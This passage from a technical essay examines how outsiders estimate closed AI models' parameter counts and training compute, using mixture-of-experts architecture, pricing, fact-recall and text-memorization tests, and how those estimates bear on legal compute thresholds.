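Finlayson and colleagues limited their estimate to active parameters because the total could be much higher if gpt-3.5-turbo is a mixture of experts. Of two such models from 2024, OLMoE uses 18% of its parameters on each token, and DeepSeek-V2, according to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), uses 9%. At those shares, 7 billion active parameters would mean a total of 38 to 79 billion. Knowing the width does not help an outsider tell whether the total is 7 billion or in that range.

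### Models with the same width and different sizes

Two open-weight models with the same width and depth can have very different parameter counts. The table compares the models' published sizes with what the dense rule gives, leaving out embeddings.

| Model | Year | Width | Depth | 12Ld² | Active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 4,096 | 32 | 6.4 billion | 8.0 billion | 8.0 billion |
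| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 4,096 | 43 | 8.7 billion | 13 billion | 284 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 7,168 | 61 | 37.6 billion | 37 billion | 671 billion |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 7,168 | 61 | 37.6 billion | 33 billion | 688 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 7,168 | 61 | 37.6 billion | 32.6 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 7,168 | 61 | 37.6 billion | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 7,168 | 93 | 57.3 billion | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion |

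The figures for the two V4 models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's own report. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives the shape of DeepSeek-V3, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a model built for a South Korean government project. Lockwood, in *Kimi K2.5*, gives the depth and both parameter counts for Kimi K2, which forms the main part of the later K2.5. SemiAnalysis gives the width of K2.5. The figures for the largest model come from Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page.

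Four of these models have the same width and depth, yet the largest has more than twice as many parameters as the smallest. The gap is larger at a width of 4,096, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 35 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B also has that width, and *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026) reports that it has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. An outsider who applied the inference about gpt-3.5-turbo to this model would underestimate even its active parameters by a factor of three.

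Models can also rank differently by total size than by active size. Kimi K2 has over 50% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but uses fewer on each token.

Finlayson and colleagues suggested that customers could track the width of the model behind an API, since a change in width would presumably mean a change in size. That is sensible, but an unchanged width is only weak evidence that the size is unchanged. DeepSeek kept width and depth the same between V3 and V4-Pro while more than doubling the total parameter count.

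### Where the extra parameters are

*How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) gives a full count for a Llama-style mixture-of-experts model. With M for the number of mixture-of-experts layers, n for the number of experts in each and h for an expert's inner size, it comes to:

N = 2Vd + L · (2 + 2r) · d² + 3dh · [(L − M) + M · n] + M · d · n + (2L + 1) · d

The third term counts the small networks, one in each ordinary layer and n in each of the others. The fourth counts the routers, which choose the experts for each token. To get the active count, the outsider replaces n in the third term with k, the number of experts each token uses.

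All 43 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash are mixture-of-experts layers. Each expert has 3 × 4,096 × 2,048 weights, or about 25 million. Each layer has 257 experts, so the experts hold 278 billion of the model's 284 billion parameters. A token uses seven experts in each layer, one shared by all tokens and six others. Their combined inner size is 7 × 2,048 = 14,336, the same as that of the single network in each layer of Llama 3 8B. A token therefore passes through networks of the same total size in each layer of both models, but each DeepSeek-V4-Flash layer has another 250 experts that the token doesn't use.

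DeepSeek-V3 follows the same pattern. Its ordinary layers have a network with an inner size of 18,432, and in its other layers each token uses nine experts of 2,048 each, which also add up to 18,432. This is why the dense rule estimates active parameters fairly well. Its estimate is within a factor of two of the active count in every row of the table, but it is 18 to 49 times too low for the total count of the mixture-of-experts models. Developers don't have to follow this pattern, and Kimi K3, with 16 chosen experts of 3,072 each, already departs from it somewhat.

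In controlled experiments, adding experts raises the total parameter count while width, depth and active parameters stay the same. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares two models with a width of 1,664, 15 layers and 998 million active parameters. The dense one has 998 million parameters in total, and the one with experts has 8.5 billion. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) includes a set of small models with 5 layers and a width of 240. Outside the embeddings, they all have 4.6 million active parameters, but their totals range from 4.6 to 222 million. Developers also add experts to full-scale models. A.X K1 had 192 per layer and A.X K2 has 256, which increased the total and left the active count at 33 billion.

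Models of the same size can also have different shapes. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* includes a dense model with 18 layers and a width of 1,536, and a mixture of experts with half as many layers and half the width. Both have 1.01 billion parameters.

### What remains unknown

Width and depth don't determine M, n, h, k, r or the vocabulary size. Even an outsider who learned all of these could get the total parameter count wrong, because developers also change the design of the experts.

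The formula has a factor of 3 because an expert usually consists of three d × h matrices (*MoRE*, 2026). The model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses experts with only two matrices, so the formula would overstate their parameter count by 50%. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each of 92 layers. With the full width of 7,168, the formula gives 5.4 trillion parameters for the experts alone, nearly twice the model's published total of 2.8 trillion. But its model card lists a "latent" dimension of 3,584 for the experts, half the width. If the experts work on vectors of that length, they hold 2.7 trillion parameters, which fits the published total.

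Going from an active count to a total is therefore largely guesswork. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists several recent open-weight models that use only about 3% of their parameters on each token, while the smaller gpt-oss model uses 17%. If an outsider estimated from width and depth that a closed model has 40 billion active parameters, its total could be anywhere from 230 billion to 1.4 trillion, given these shares. To narrow that range, the outsider needs other evidence, such as how well the model answers questions about obscure facts or what the provider charges for it.

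Even the active count depends on which parameters are included. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports 3.31 billion active parameters without the input embeddings and 3.75 billion with them, a difference of 13%. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has two active counts because, according to Raschka, it uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing. An estimate from response times on long prompts would mostly reflect the smaller number.

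## Estimating size without knowing the architecture

An outsider can estimate a closed model's size without measuring its width. Larger models score higher on tests, cost more to run, generate text more slowly and recall more facts, and customers can observe all of this. A leaked width is therefore useful only to the extent that it improves these estimates.

### Matching scores to a published family

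OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper described eight models, with about 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gave their benchmark scores. The company then sold four models, ada, babbage, curie and davinci, without stating their sizes. In 2021 Leo Gao ran these four through the same benchmarks for EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, and looked for the closest matches to the scores in the paper. The table shows accuracy on three of the tests.

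| Model | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 54.3% | 43.6% | 70.2% |
| ada | 51.6% | 43.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-3, 760 million | 60.4% | 51.0% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 63.6% | 54.7% | 75.1% |
| babbage | 62.4% | 54.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 67.1% | 62.8% | 75.6% |

Curie and davinci matched the 6.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter models just as closely. EleutherAI called the result "pretty suggestive" but not ironclad, because its tests differed slightly from OpenAI's and OpenAI had probably kept adjusting the models.

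Three years later, Carlini and colleagues measured widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The GPT-3 paper gives the same widths for its 350-million-parameter and 1.3-billion-parameter models, both of which have 24 layers. For ada, the dense rule gives 12 × 24 × 1,024², or 302 million parameters, and the embeddings add 51 million, for a total of 353 million, close to the published figure. The neighbouring models in the family have widths of 768, 1,536 and 2,560, so the measurement would have exposed a wrong guess. It confirmed, for about $3, the sizes people had believed since 2021.

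The width is a little more informative for babbage-002, a later OpenAI model. Its width of 1,536 is smaller than babbage's, so the two models can't share a design despite their similar names. It matches the width of the 760-million-parameter GPT-3 model, but an outsider can't tell whether the sizes match without knowing the depth.

Gao's approach worked because OpenAI had published the sizes and scores of a family of models. OpenAI has published nothing comparable for GPT-4 or its successors, so later estimates have had to use other evidence.

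### Inferring size from speed and price

To generate a token, the chips must read all of a model's active weights from memory. Suppose a chip reads 5 trillion bytes a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H200, and a dense model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each. The chip can read the whole model 50 times a second, so a customer gets at most 50 tokens a second. A model half that size could reach 100. A provider can go faster by splitting the model across several chips, though communication between them takes time. It can also serve many customers with each pass through the weights, which lowers the cost per token but slows each customer's output.

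Prices give a second clue to a model's size. A provider that pays $3 an hour for a chip and charges $10 per million tokens must sell 300,000 tokens per chip every hour, or 83 a second, to break even. The larger the model, the harder it is to reach that rate while keeping each customer's replies fast.

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, applied this reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-4o for the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, which suggested that GPT-4o was much smaller. Erdil then modelled the cost of running GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on H200s at $3 an hour. Allowing for some profit, a model about an eighth the size of GPT-4 best matched GPT-4o's speed and price. He took GPT-4 to have 1.8 trillion parameters,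 so he estimated around 200 billion for GPT-4o, and he warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. He guessed 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and more expensive.

The factor of two is probably too optimistic. Erdil gives no source for GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. If GPT-4 had half as many, the estimate for GPT-4o would also halve. His scaling also assumes that GPT-4o uses the same share of its parameters on each token as GPT-4. Speed depends mainly on the number of parameters used per token, so if GPT-4o used half that share, it could have twice the estimated total and run at about the same speed. Better chips or software can also speed up a large model, which would make an estimate based on speed too low.

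Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, estimated model size from prices alone. They used an April 2026 version of a public list of about 276 models and, for each year, fitted a separate curve to the sizes and prices of the models with known parameter counts. The correlation between size and input price rose from 0.38 in 2024 to 0.80 in 2026, which they interpreted as a sign that prices were becoming more informative.

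Their estimates for closed models are still hard to believe. They put Claude Opus 4.7 at 46 trillion parameters, with a range of 14 to 150 trillion, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The estimate is 74 trillion for GPT-5.2 but 11 trillion for the more expensive GPT-5.4, because the two models fall on different years' curves. For GPT-5.2 Pro the method gives about 145,000 trillion, which Premoli and colleagues include as a warning that the curve fails outside the price range of the models used to fit it.

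On the 2026 curve, doubling the price quadruples the estimated size, and on the 2025 curve it multiplies the size by eight. Any profit margin therefore inflates the size estimate proportionally more than it inflates the price. Many companies can host the same open-weight model and compete on price, while the developer of a closed model can charge well above cost. A curve fitted to open-weight prices will therefore overestimate the size of closed models sold at high margins.

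### Counting obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. A model has to store a fact like the founding year of a small museum because it can't compute it like the answer to an arithmetic problem. Earlier experiments suggested that models store about 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter. Picking one year out of 500 plausible ones takes about nine bits, so storing many such facts requires many parameters.

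This minimum is useless if taken literally, because the answers to 1,400 such questions would fit in about 6,300 parameters. The questions are useful instead as a sample of what the model has stored. Small models store only facts that appear often on the web, while larger models also store rarer ones, so the rarest facts a model can reproduce indicate how much it has stored overall.

Li's test has seven levels of 200 questions. The questions range from the capital of Norway, in the easiest level, to which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill, in the hardest. To sort the questions, Li ran them on six models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and noted the smallest model that answered each correctly. Most of the harder questions came from the database Wikidata and from records of computer scientists' publications. Another AI model graded the answers.

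The revised version of the paper calibrates the test on 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The resulting line is

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(N)

where the score is a percentage and N is in billions. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, and (82.6 − 24.2) / 15.9 is 3.67, so N is 10^3.67, or about 4,700 billion. The 90% interval runs from 3.2 times smaller to 3.2 times larger, which for GPT-5.5 means 1.5 to 15 trillion. When Li held out each open-weight model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two.

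Scores for mixture-of-experts models followed total parameters more closely than active parameters (R² of 0.67 against 0.41, where 1 is a perfect fit). Li also found no sign that newer models recall more facts per parameter, so older models can still be used for calibration. Ordinary benchmarks are less useful for estimating size. Across 30 open-weight models, size explained 90% of the variation in scores on Li's test, but only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

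The results also help explain the odd price-based estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro costs 12 times as much as GPT-5.2, but their scores on Li's test were close (68.8% versus 68.0%), so customers are probably paying for more computation per answer rather than a much larger model.

### How the estimates changed

The first version, from April 2026, gave much larger figures for several closed models. The revised figures in the table come from the new scores and the line above. For each model, they use the better of its results with and without reasoning.

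| Model | First version | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 740 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 720 billion | 390 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 billion | 47 billion |

In the paper's first version, a correct answer earned a point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point. A small model that guessed at all 200 of the hardest questions and got ten right would therefore average −0.9 points per question on that level. The paper stated that such negative scores counted in full, but an independent reanalysis found that the code rounded them up to zero. This raised the scores of small models, which flattened the calibration line. On a flatter line, each extra point of score corresponds to a bigger increase in size, so the size estimates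 for the largest models increased.

Li later measured the effect of rounding negative scores up, using a corrected set of questions. With the original penalty, the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.9 trillion parameters with the rounding and 1.5 trillion without it. But without the rounding, the line also fits the open-weight models less well and the interval widens from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 5.4, so 1.5 trillion isn't clearly the better estimate.

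The revision removes the penalty, which leaves no negative scores to round. Li also repaired questions with ambiguous names or wrong answers. The argument for dropping the penalty is that researchers then have fewer settings to adjust until the results look right. That is sensible, but the choice still favours some developers' models over others. With no penalty, GPT-4.1 is estimated at 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7, without reasoning, at 538 billion. If each wrong answer loses two points and negative scores still round up to zero, GPT-4.1 falls to 1.3 trillion and Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion. The estimates shift because GPT-4.1 guesses when it lacks the answer, whereas Claude models more often decline to respond. Both settings fit the open-weight models about equally well, so the calibration doesn't show which is right for closed models.

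Refusals can badly distort the estimate. On the fifth level, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85%. The revised line gives 1.1 trillion parameters for the older model and 49 billion for the newer one without reasoning. Anthropic is unlikely to have replaced a model with one less than a twentieth its size. Li treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

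The method also sometimes fails on models of known size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the test puts it at 181 billion without reasoning and 2.2 trillion with it. The test puts Hermes 3, a retrained version of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, at 22 billion. The first version's calibration excluded models that refused very often or had degraded recall, which made the interval look narrower. An outsider can see whether a closed model refuses often but can't easily tell whether later training has damaged its recall.

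The calibration includes few models above 1 trillion parameters and none above 1.6 trillion, so estimates for the largest models, including GPT-5.5, are extrapolations. Adding Kimi K3 to the calibration would help.

### Predicting the next word of famous books

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tested models on popular texts rather than obscure facts. The 37 texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, appear many times in nearly every model's training data. A program shows the model between 4 and 24 consecutive words from one of them and asks for the next word. Larger models usually predict more of these words correctly.

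For each text and each of six lengths, the program tests 100 random positions with five wordings of the request. Four obscure texts serve as a baseline. This makes 123,000 queries per model, but the queries are short, so they use only a few million input tokens and usually under a million output tokens. That would cost roughly $100 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. However, the method only works on models where customers can turn reasoning off, which rules out GPT-6 Astra itself.

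Some evidence supports the assumption that models have seen these texts about equally often. Nikolić compared which texts were easier for each of 56 models. The average rank correlation was 0.91 for the popular texts and 0.43 for the obscure ones.

He then estimated size in two ways. The first combines all of a model's accuracy figures into one index, z, which works much like a weighted average. On 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, he fitted

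N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

with N in billions, so each increase of about 1.1 in z doubles the estimated size. When he held out each model and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two. He therefore halves the estimate to get a lower bound. The 19 models included Hermes 3, so its memory for famous texts evidently survived the changes that misled Li's test.

The second way compares the target with each dense model directly. If the target is more accurate across the texts by a statistically significant margin, Nikolić concludes that the target is larger than that model. On pairs of dense models, about 90% of these conclusions were correct. The final lower bound is the higher of the two results.

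For mixture-of-experts models, the lower bounds can be far below the true size. On 16 open-weight models, they ranged from 11% to 86% of the listed total. The highest, for WizardLM-2 8x22B, was probably too high, although Nikolić reports that none was. He lists the model at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 × 22, and sets its lower bound at 151 billion. But it is a version of Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters because its experts share the rest of the network, so the bound is about 7% too high. Without that model, the highest bound is 60% of the listed total.

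Nikolić then tested 21 closed models. His lower bounds include 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, 111 billion for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and 49 billion for Claude Haiku 4.5. Several models share the 405 billion bound because the largest dense models available for comparison are that size. The bound for Claude Sonnet 4 is eight times Li's revised estimate without reasoning, which supports the view that refusals kept much of the model's knowledge from being measured.

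In his results, Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, with 1 trillion, have the same lower bound as OpenAI's models, 111 billion. Models with the same bound can therefore differ in size by at least a factor of 2.5. This weakens his case that the identical bounds for OpenAI's models are a sign that the company has stopped making them larger.

### Estimates that met a disclosed size

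Developers rarely reveal a closed model's size later, so estimates can seldom be checked. The clearest case where one could be is Grok. In 2025, Thompson, who keeps a running table of AI models, estimated that Grok-3 and Grok-4 each had about 3 trillion parameters. Later that year, in November, xAI's chief executive said that both were "based on a 3 trillion parameter model" (quoted in Thompson, 2026).

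That is a good result, but it counts as only one correct estimate because Thompson assumed that Grok-4 reused Grok-3's base model. He also picked this example himself. His method combines prices, benchmark scores, the developer's supply of chips, rumours and private information from AI companies, so nobody else can repeat it or tell which clue mattered. He treats each estimate as the middle of a wide range, so a listed 2 trillion parameters means roughly 1 to 3 trillion.

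Li's first version estimated that Grok-3 has 2.1 trillion parameters and Grok-4 has 3.2 trillion. The revised line gives about 2.0 trillion for both. That is a third too low, an error well within the interval, and the similar estimates are consistent with the statement that the two share a base model.

MiMo-V2-Pro provides another check, because Li's results list no size for it. Its score without reasoning corresponds to about 300 billion parameters, but Nikolić lists 1 trillion. The estimate is too low by a factor of 3.4, just outside the 90% interval. Nikolić's own formula gave 198 billion before he halved it.

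### How the methods compare

| Method | What an outsider needs | What it estimates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark matching (EleutherAI) | API access and a published family of similar models | Total parameters | Widths later fitted both matches that researchers could check |
| Speed and price (Erdil) | Public prices and speeds, and a reference model of known size | Mainly active parameters; the total by assumption | Factor of 2 by his own guess |
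| Price alone (Premoli and colleagues) | A price list | Total parameters | Stated range of 3 to 7 times either way; estimates implausibly high |
| Obscure facts (Li) | Answers to 1,400 questions and a model to grade them | Total parameters | Factor of 3.2 either way for 90% of models; worse with refusals |
| Famous texts (Nikolić) | 123,000 short queries with reasoning off | Lower bound on total parameters | Usually 11% to 60% of the true total for mixtures of experts |

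The two tests of memory are the most useful for current closed models, because they need only text replies and their authors checked them on dozens of models of known size. NightVision, by Ellis and colleagues, requires logprobs and billions of calls. Even with the true width supplied, its parameter estimates for open-weight models above 3 billion parameters were off by about 53% on average.

The methods can also disagree sharply. For GPT-4.1 mini, Li's revised line gives about 500 billion parameters, while Nikolić's formula gives 21 billion, with a lower bound of 12 billion. This is possibly because OpenAI trained the model not to recite books, which would weaken the signal Nikolić's method uses. The gap is far wider than either method's error on most models of known size.

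### When a known width would help

Knowing a model's width is most useful when the outsider has a short list of candidates with different widths, as with ada and babbage. It is also more useful if the outsider knows the model is dense. Suppose Li's line gives an estimate of 8 billion parameters for such a model, with an interval of 2.5 to 26 billion. Published dense models with a width of 4,096 have 7 to 11 billion parameters, so learning that the model has this width would narrow the range considerably.

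For a large mixture of experts, the width hardly constrains the total parameter count. If Li's line gives 1 trillion parameters, the interval runs from about 310 billion to 3.2 trillion. The open-weight models with a width of 7,168 in the previous section range from 671 billion to 2.8 trillion, so knowing the width narrows the interval only slightly. Even this narrowing relies on five models, four of them from two developers, and another company could choose differently.

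A model's width gives a rough guide to its number of active parameters, which neither memory test measures. Combining that figure with an estimate of total parameters can indicate whether the model is dense. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo is a rare case with the necessary evidence, assuming that OpenAI served the same model under that name in 2024 and 2026. Finlayson and colleagues inferred from its width that it has about 7 billion active parameters. Li's revised line gives a total of about 245 billion, with an interval of 77 to 780 billion. If the model were dense, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, Li's estimate would be at least 22 times too high. The largest overestimate for any model of known size in Li's results is a factor of 5.4. The model is therefore probably a mixture of experts, if the inference from the width is roughly right.

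Nikolić's formula gives only 17 billion parameters, or 7% of 245 billion. That is hard to reconcile with a total of 245 billion, because his lowest result for a mixture of experts was 20% of the true total. A total of around 80 billion would fall just within the error ranges of both methods. With 7 billion active parameters, the model would then use about 9% of its weights on each token, the same share as DeepSeek-V2. This estimate is speculative, but the outsider could not have reached it from the width or the memory tests alone.

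## From parameter count to training compute

The usual estimate of a transformer's training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the parameter count and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. An outsider who has worked out N from width and depth still needs D, which developers of closed models rarely publish.

### Why the factor is 6

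When a model processes a token, it multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight, or 2N per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight. This pass needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass, so it takes another 4N operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute compiles its database of AI models, uses the same ratio. The toy model with 96 weights would need 192 + 384 = 576 training operations per token.

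D counts text again each time it is repeated in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes D about 10 trillion.

In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the experts process each token, so N has to be the active parameter count. For Kimi K3, using the total count would overstate the compute 27-fold. An estimate from width and depth is therefore more useful here than one from the memory tests, which measure the total.

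The formula also ignores the operations that attention uses to compare tokens with each other. With a context of ℓ tokens, these comparisons take about 2 · L · ℓ · d operations per token in the forward pass. The weights take 2N, or 24 · L · d² by the dense rule, so the comparisons add a fraction ℓ / (12d) to the total. At a width of 4,096, training on texts of 8,192 tokens adds about 17%, while texts of 131,072 tokens would nearly quadruple the total. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats this extra work as negligible if the parameter count is much larger than a twelfth of the context length, a test that practically every language model passes. This appears to be a slip, because the derivation requires the width, not the parameter count, to be much larger than a twelfth of the context length.

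### How much depends on the data

The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed training budget. At that ratio, training a model with 8 billion parameters takes 160 billion tokens and 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 94 times as much. The two models could have the same width, depth and parameter count.

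Developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to serve. Erdil's example is Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained with more compute than Llama 2 70B without increasing the size. The two models also have the same width and depth.

The European Commission worked out the compute of several small models without naming them. Four of its language models show how little the parameter count reveals:

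| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 870 | 7.5 × 10²² |
| 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 4,800 | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ |

The smallest model has less than a sixth of the largest one's parameters but took 1.7 times as much compute to train. Large models usually have fewer training tokens per parameter, since nobody has enough data to train a 400-billion-parameter model on 60,000 tokens per parameter. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 39 per parameter.

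Suppose an outsider's estimate of N could be off by a factor of 3 either way, and the estimate of D by a factor of 10. If the errors are independent, the compute estimate could be off by a factor of about 13. Learning N exactly would reduce that only to 10. If D were also uncertain by a factor of 3, learning N exactly would help more, reducing the error from a factor of 4.7 to 3.

Assuming a fixed number of tokens per parameter makes errors in N matter more, because D then rises with N and compute rises with N². If N is the cube rule's estimate from the width alone, the compute estimate is proportional to the sixth power of the width, so a width that is 10% too high makes the compute estimate 77% too high.

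### What the formula leaves out

If D is the number of tokens in the original training text, 6ND covers only the compute for pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. Writing a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes another 6N, and D includes none of these tokens.

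The amount of post-training compute varies widely. DeepSeek reported that its post-training budget for V3.2, a late-2025 model, was more than 10% of the pre-training cost. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. Grok 3 and Grok 4 share a base model, so the formula could give the same figure for both, even though Grok 4 may have taken nearly twice the compute.

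Synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, can cause a much larger error. Erdil points out that it lets developers put more compute into each training token without making the model bigger. Generating a trillion tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, while training an 8-billion-parameter model on them takes only 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. If the developer keeps one token in ten, generating enough text to end up with a trillion tokens takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 42 times the 6ND estimate for the smaller model.

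In distillation, the smaller model also benefits from the compute that went into training the larger one. Erdil thought in 2024 that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. Experiments and failed runs also add to the compute used to develop a model without changing its N or D.

Whether to include these costs depends on the purpose. Someone estimating a company's spending would want all of them. The European Commission wants the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and draws the line as follows:

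| Compute spent on | Included? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning updates | Yes |
| Writing private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights went into this one | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score attempts in reinforcement learning | No |
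| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |

Some of these boundaries are debatable. If a developer trains a huge model, never sells it and distils it into a small one, the developer can leave out the compute used to train the huge model, but has to count the compute the huge model used to write private text for the small one.

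### Estimating compute from chips

The other common method needs no architecture at all:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. The European Commission uses it to estimate the training compute of a model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. Each H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second, so at 50% utilisation the training run used about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

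Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30% to 50%. At 30%, the same chip time gives about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, so the guess about utilisation affects the estimate, but much less than a guess about D does. Better data on utilisation would help, since Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models when it analysed the growth of training compute.

For closed models, the bigger problem is usually working out how long training ran. OpenAI used 100,000 or more chips for GPT-6 Astra. If those chips were only as fast as H100s, which date from 2022, and ran at 40% utilisation, they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in about a month. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that training passed 10²⁵ FLOP from a single sentence in a product launch, without knowing the model's width.

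A known width could still be useful when combined with a chip-based estimate. If the chip-based estimate is 10²⁶ FLOP and the width suggests 100 billion active parameters, solving for D gives about 170 trillion tokens. That would suggest either an enormous dataset or a great deal of reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

When a developer doesn't report its training compute, Epoch AI prefers to estimate it by counting operations if it has enough information, because chip-based estimates usually involve a guess about utilisation. If it lacks the data for either method, it can use benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, finds the compute that matches the closed model's scores, and combines the result with what it knows about the developer's chips. It has restricted the comparison to models of similar efficiency, and it warns against using these estimates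 to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since that would be circular.

Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three ratings, which stand for 90% confidence intervals:

- Confident: within a factor of 3 either way.
- Likely: within a factor of 10.
- Speculative: within a factor of 31.

The rating reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain. GPT-4 is rated speculative because its compute estimate depends on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of training. A speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP would have an interval from 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁷, which is too wide to show which side of a legal threshold a model falls on.

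### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the July 2026 amendments left the threshold unchanged.

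California and New York set their training-compute thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. California counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

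With 20 training tokens per parameter, D = 20N and 6ND becomes 120N², so a dense model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP at about 290 billion parameters. With 200 tokens per parameter, it reaches that total at about 90 billion.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters needed for 10²⁵ FLOP | Parameters needed for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 289 billion | 913 billion |
| 200 | 91 billion | 289 billion |
| 2,000 | 29 billion | 91 billion |

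An outsider who knew that a dense model had exactly 150 billion parameters still couldn't tell whether the EU's presumption applied. For mixtures of experts, using the wrong parameter count can also change the answer. DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, would need 45 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who used its total of 671 billion would think 2.5 trillion tokens were enough. The European Commission's version of the formula uses the total parameter count, but the Commission offers it only for some dense models.

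Architecture is more useful for ruling a model out. If gpt-3.5-turbo has 7 billion active parameters, as its width suggests, its training would have needed 238 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold, roughly 16 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. Even at 11 billion parameters, it would have needed about 150 trillion. The model is therefore very unlikely to have reached the threshold, although its age and low price already suggested this.

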